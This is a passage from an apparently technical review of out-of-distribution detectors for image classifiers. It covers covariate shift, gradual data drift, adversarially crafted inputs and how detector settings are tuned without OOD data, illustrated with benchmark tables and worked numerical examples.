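| Several labels per image | 70.1 | 66.2 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
| Average | 68.0 | 69.0 | 68.1 | 65.2 |

GradNorm, again the only method that uses parameter gradients, came 17th of the 21 by average AUROC. It clearly succeeded only on BigGAN images, which most detectors ranked as more normal than real photographs. Judging by MSP, the network was, if anything, more confident about the generated images, so GradNorm's advantage probably came from those images' shorter activations.

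FSSD and SCOD also detected covariate shifts in their inventors' experiments, where flagging a shifted input counted as correct. This benchmark did not include FSSD, SCOD, GradPCA or any other detector that compares gradients.

The average is hard to interpret because a high AUROC is not always desirable. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same thousand classes, and a user who wants the detector to accept them would prefer an AUROC of 50%. A benchmark for this user would have to separate the shifted images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier made this distinction for unshifted test images, where simple probability scores such as MSP were best at finding the mistakes.

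The two tables together allow a rough estimate of how detectors perform when shifted images count as ID. Energy separates ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet images with an AUROC of 87.0%, but it separates near-OOD images from ordinary ImageNet images with an AUROC of only 75.9%. It therefore tends to score known objects in an unusual style as more abnormal than unknown objects in ordinary photographs. If the scores in all three groups were normally distributed with equal spread, Energy would separate near-OOD images from ImageNet-R with an AUROC of about 34%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The same calculation gives 54% for GradNorm, which reacts less to style. Both figures are estimates from published averages, not measured full-spectrum results.

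Kernel detectors can raise false alarms here even if the network's predictions don't change. In the earlier GradPCA example, a familiar image had the gradient (3, 1, 0.2) and a score of 0.99. Suppose a new camera adds 0.8 to the third component, so that the centred gradient becomes (1, −1, 1). The part of the gradient that distinguishes the two classes is unchanged, but the score falls to 0.82, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the image.

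This can happen because a gradient depends on the input to each layer as well as on the network's output. Two inputs with the same hidden activations and output can therefore have different gradients, as in the earlier network with one hidden unit. The difference is useful if the second input shows an unknown class. But if it shows the same object in different light, a gradient detector may flag it even though the network has correctly learned to ignore the change. Brightness can also change a score directly, as it does in networks without biases.

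### Drift of the normal data

Sometimes the normal data change gradually, for example as a camera ages or the seasons pass. While the classifier remains accurate, an ideal detector would keep its false-alarm rate on individual inputs steady. It would also warn the operator that the data as a whole have shifted, a task suited to a batch test such as the one by Jia and colleagues.

A fixed threshold does neither. Suppose ID scores on clean data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have mean −3 and the same spread. A threshold of −1.645 flags 5% of ID inputs. If drift lowers all the scores by the same amount, the results are:

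| Fall in all scores | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 91% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 97% | 98.3% |
| 1 | 26% | 99% | 98.3% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

When both groups' scores fall by one standard deviation, there are five times as many false alarms. AUROC doesn't change because the groups keep their relative positions, so a benchmark that reports only AUROC wouldn't show the increase.

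The results on covariate shift suggest how large the effect could be. Again assuming normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary ImageNet images would flag roughly these shares of the shifted ones:

| Shifted images | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 9% | 7% |
| ImageNet-C | 37% | 33% |
| ImageNet-R | 48% | 18% |

Even a new collection of photographs from the same classes would nearly double Energy's false alarms.

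The operator could reset the threshold using recent inputs, but some of these may be OOD. If 10% of recent inputs are OOD and the new threshold flags the lowest-scoring 5%, the detector can catch at most half of the OOD inputs, even if it scores all of them below the in-distribution inputs.

With GradPCA, another possible correction is to update the mean gradient. If drift adds 0.8 to the third component of every image's gradient in the camera example, the mean gradient moves by the same amount. Replacing the old mean (2, 2, 0) with (2, 2, 0.8) turns the centred gradient back into (1, −1, 0.2) and restores the score of 0.99. This works only if drift moves all the gradients equally, and Seleznova and colleagues did not propose or test this correction. Retraining the network on recent data is more disruptive because the stored gradients come from the old weights, so the detector has to recompute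 them all.

Neither benchmark includes gradual drift over time, so they provide no direct evidence of how gradient or kernel detectors perform under it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that their results may not carry over to such drift.

### Inputs crafted to look normal

An attacker may also alter an input so that the detector accepts it. Earlier work showed that crafted inputs can imitate the activations of in-distribution inputs. Seleznova and colleagues expect gradients to be harder to imitate because they have more dimensions.

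The argument holds for random gradients. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNetV2-50 has 20,480 weights. A random direction in the space of these weights has on average 0.04% (9/20,480) of its squared length in GradPCA's nine-dimensional subspace, so its score would be about 0.02.

A crafted input isn't random, though, and an attacker doesn't need to reproduce an ID gradient in every dimension, because the detector only compares a single number with a threshold. In the three-parameter example, the abnormal gradient (2.2, 2.1, 1) had a component of about 1.02 outside the subspace and only 0.07 inside it. Increasing the inside component to 2.11 raises the score to 0.9 without changing the outside component. This strategy depends on how far a permitted change to the input can move the gradient, not on the number of parameters. Against GradPCA's default version, an attacker only needs to imitate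 the last activations and the predicted class.

*GradPCA* reports no experiments with adversarial inputs in its main text. In the covariate-shift benchmark, GradNorm scored 81% on AutoAttack but only 54% on PGD. These figures are likely optimistic, because the attacks aim to change the classifier's answer, and an attacker who also targeted the detector would probably be harder to catch. GradNorm also does not use gradient directions, so its results do not test the claim about subspaces.

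### Why no detector works against everything

Some failures are unavoidable for any detector. Suppose there are three kinds of input, A, B and C, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the ID data. A detector that treats A as most normal still has to decide whether B or C is more suspicious. The table shows its AUROC if all OOD inputs are of one kind, with ties counted as half:

| Most suspicious kind | All OOD inputs are C | All OOD inputs are B |
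|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 85% |

The better choice depends on the OOD distribution, which cannot be inferred from the training data. For any detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, an OOD distribution that falls entirely within the accepted region gives the worst possible FPR95, 100%.

Seleznova and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a detector to identify only the region where ID inputs can occur. All three kinds of input lie inside that region, so the ideal detector accepts them all. This makes the task well-defined but leaves OOD inputs inside the region undetected. In practice, GradPCA also misses inputs outside the region unless their gradients leave the ID subspace.

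Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about what OOD inputs are like. To study methods that modify activations, Mondal and colleagues assumed different OOD distributions for a single activation and calculated the best transformation for each. For heavy-tailed distributions, the best transformation set small values to zero, as ASH does. With strong regularization, it limited large values for every distribution they tried, as ReAct does. GradPCA and the curvature-based variance rely on OOD gradients pointing in directions that are rare or absent in the training data.

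### Tuning and the choice of OOD data

Many detectors have settings that researchers usually choose by trying them on example OOD data. In the benchmark protocol that Mondal and colleagues followed, the tuning images for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet and those for ImageNet from OpenImage-O. Both collections also supply test sets, so a detector tuned this way has already been fitted to one of the shifts it will face. FSSD's layer weights have an even greater advantage, because Huang and colleagues fitted them separately for each pair of datasets.

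Choosing a detector's setting after looking at the test results makes the detector look better than it is, even if the setting has no effect. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the measured AUROC of each varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten measurements will be, on average, about 1.5 points above the true AUROC.

The same group studied the alternative in a separate paper. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, first show that changing the tuning set can change which detector comes out best. They then tune with the training data alone:

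1. They remove some classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. They treat the removed classes as OOD and measure how well each setting detects them.
3. They repeat this with different removed classes and choose the setting with the best average result.
4. They use that setting with the original network, which knows all the classes.

For CIFAR-10, they removed between one and five classes, ten times each, which required 50 extra networks. They compared the method with two cheaper substitutes for OOD data, images of random noise and ID images with small adversarial changes. The table gives AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. VRA is another method that modifies activations:

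| Detector | Settings to tune | Noise | Adversarial changes | Removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 1 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| ReAct | 1 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| ASH | 1 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| VRA | 3 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

The choice of tuning data hardly affected nearest neighbours, but VRA lost about 14 points when tuned on noise. Tuning can fit a detector with several settings to the peculiarities of noise images, which have little in common with photographs of unknown classes.

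Removing classes did not always work best. The paper's text says removing them gave the highest AUROC for PLF on all five OOD sets with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but its results show this on only three.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method of tuning on removed classes with tuning on the benchmark's own data. For PLF on CIFAR-10, average near-OOD AUROC was 89.7% after tuning on Tiny ImageNet images and 86.8% after tuning on removed classes. The difference roughly measures how much the chosen OOD data helped. On ImageNet, where the tuning images come from one of the far-OOD collections, PLF's far-OOD AUROC was 95.3% with them and 91.9% without. Its near-OOD AUROC was a point higher without them. For nearest neighbours, the choice of tuning data changed near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC by less than half a point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

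Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose a detector without OOD data. They trained a predictor on VGG-13 networks to recommend a shortlist of detectors based on eight measurements of neural collapse, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed detector did, reducing the shortfall by 55% to 80%. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was about 36% on near and mid shifts and 65% on far ones. On fine-tuned transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models, the predictor's shortlists were about as good as random ones. The shortlists also contained about eight detectors, so a user would still need a way to choose among them.

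None of the five detectors in the tuning study uses gradients. Removing classes would be a natural way to choose the layer for GradPCA, since the best layer is so far known only from OOD test results. It would require computing new class gradients for every extra network and would favour layers that respond to unknown classes. A layer chosen this way could still raise false alarms whenever the camera changes.
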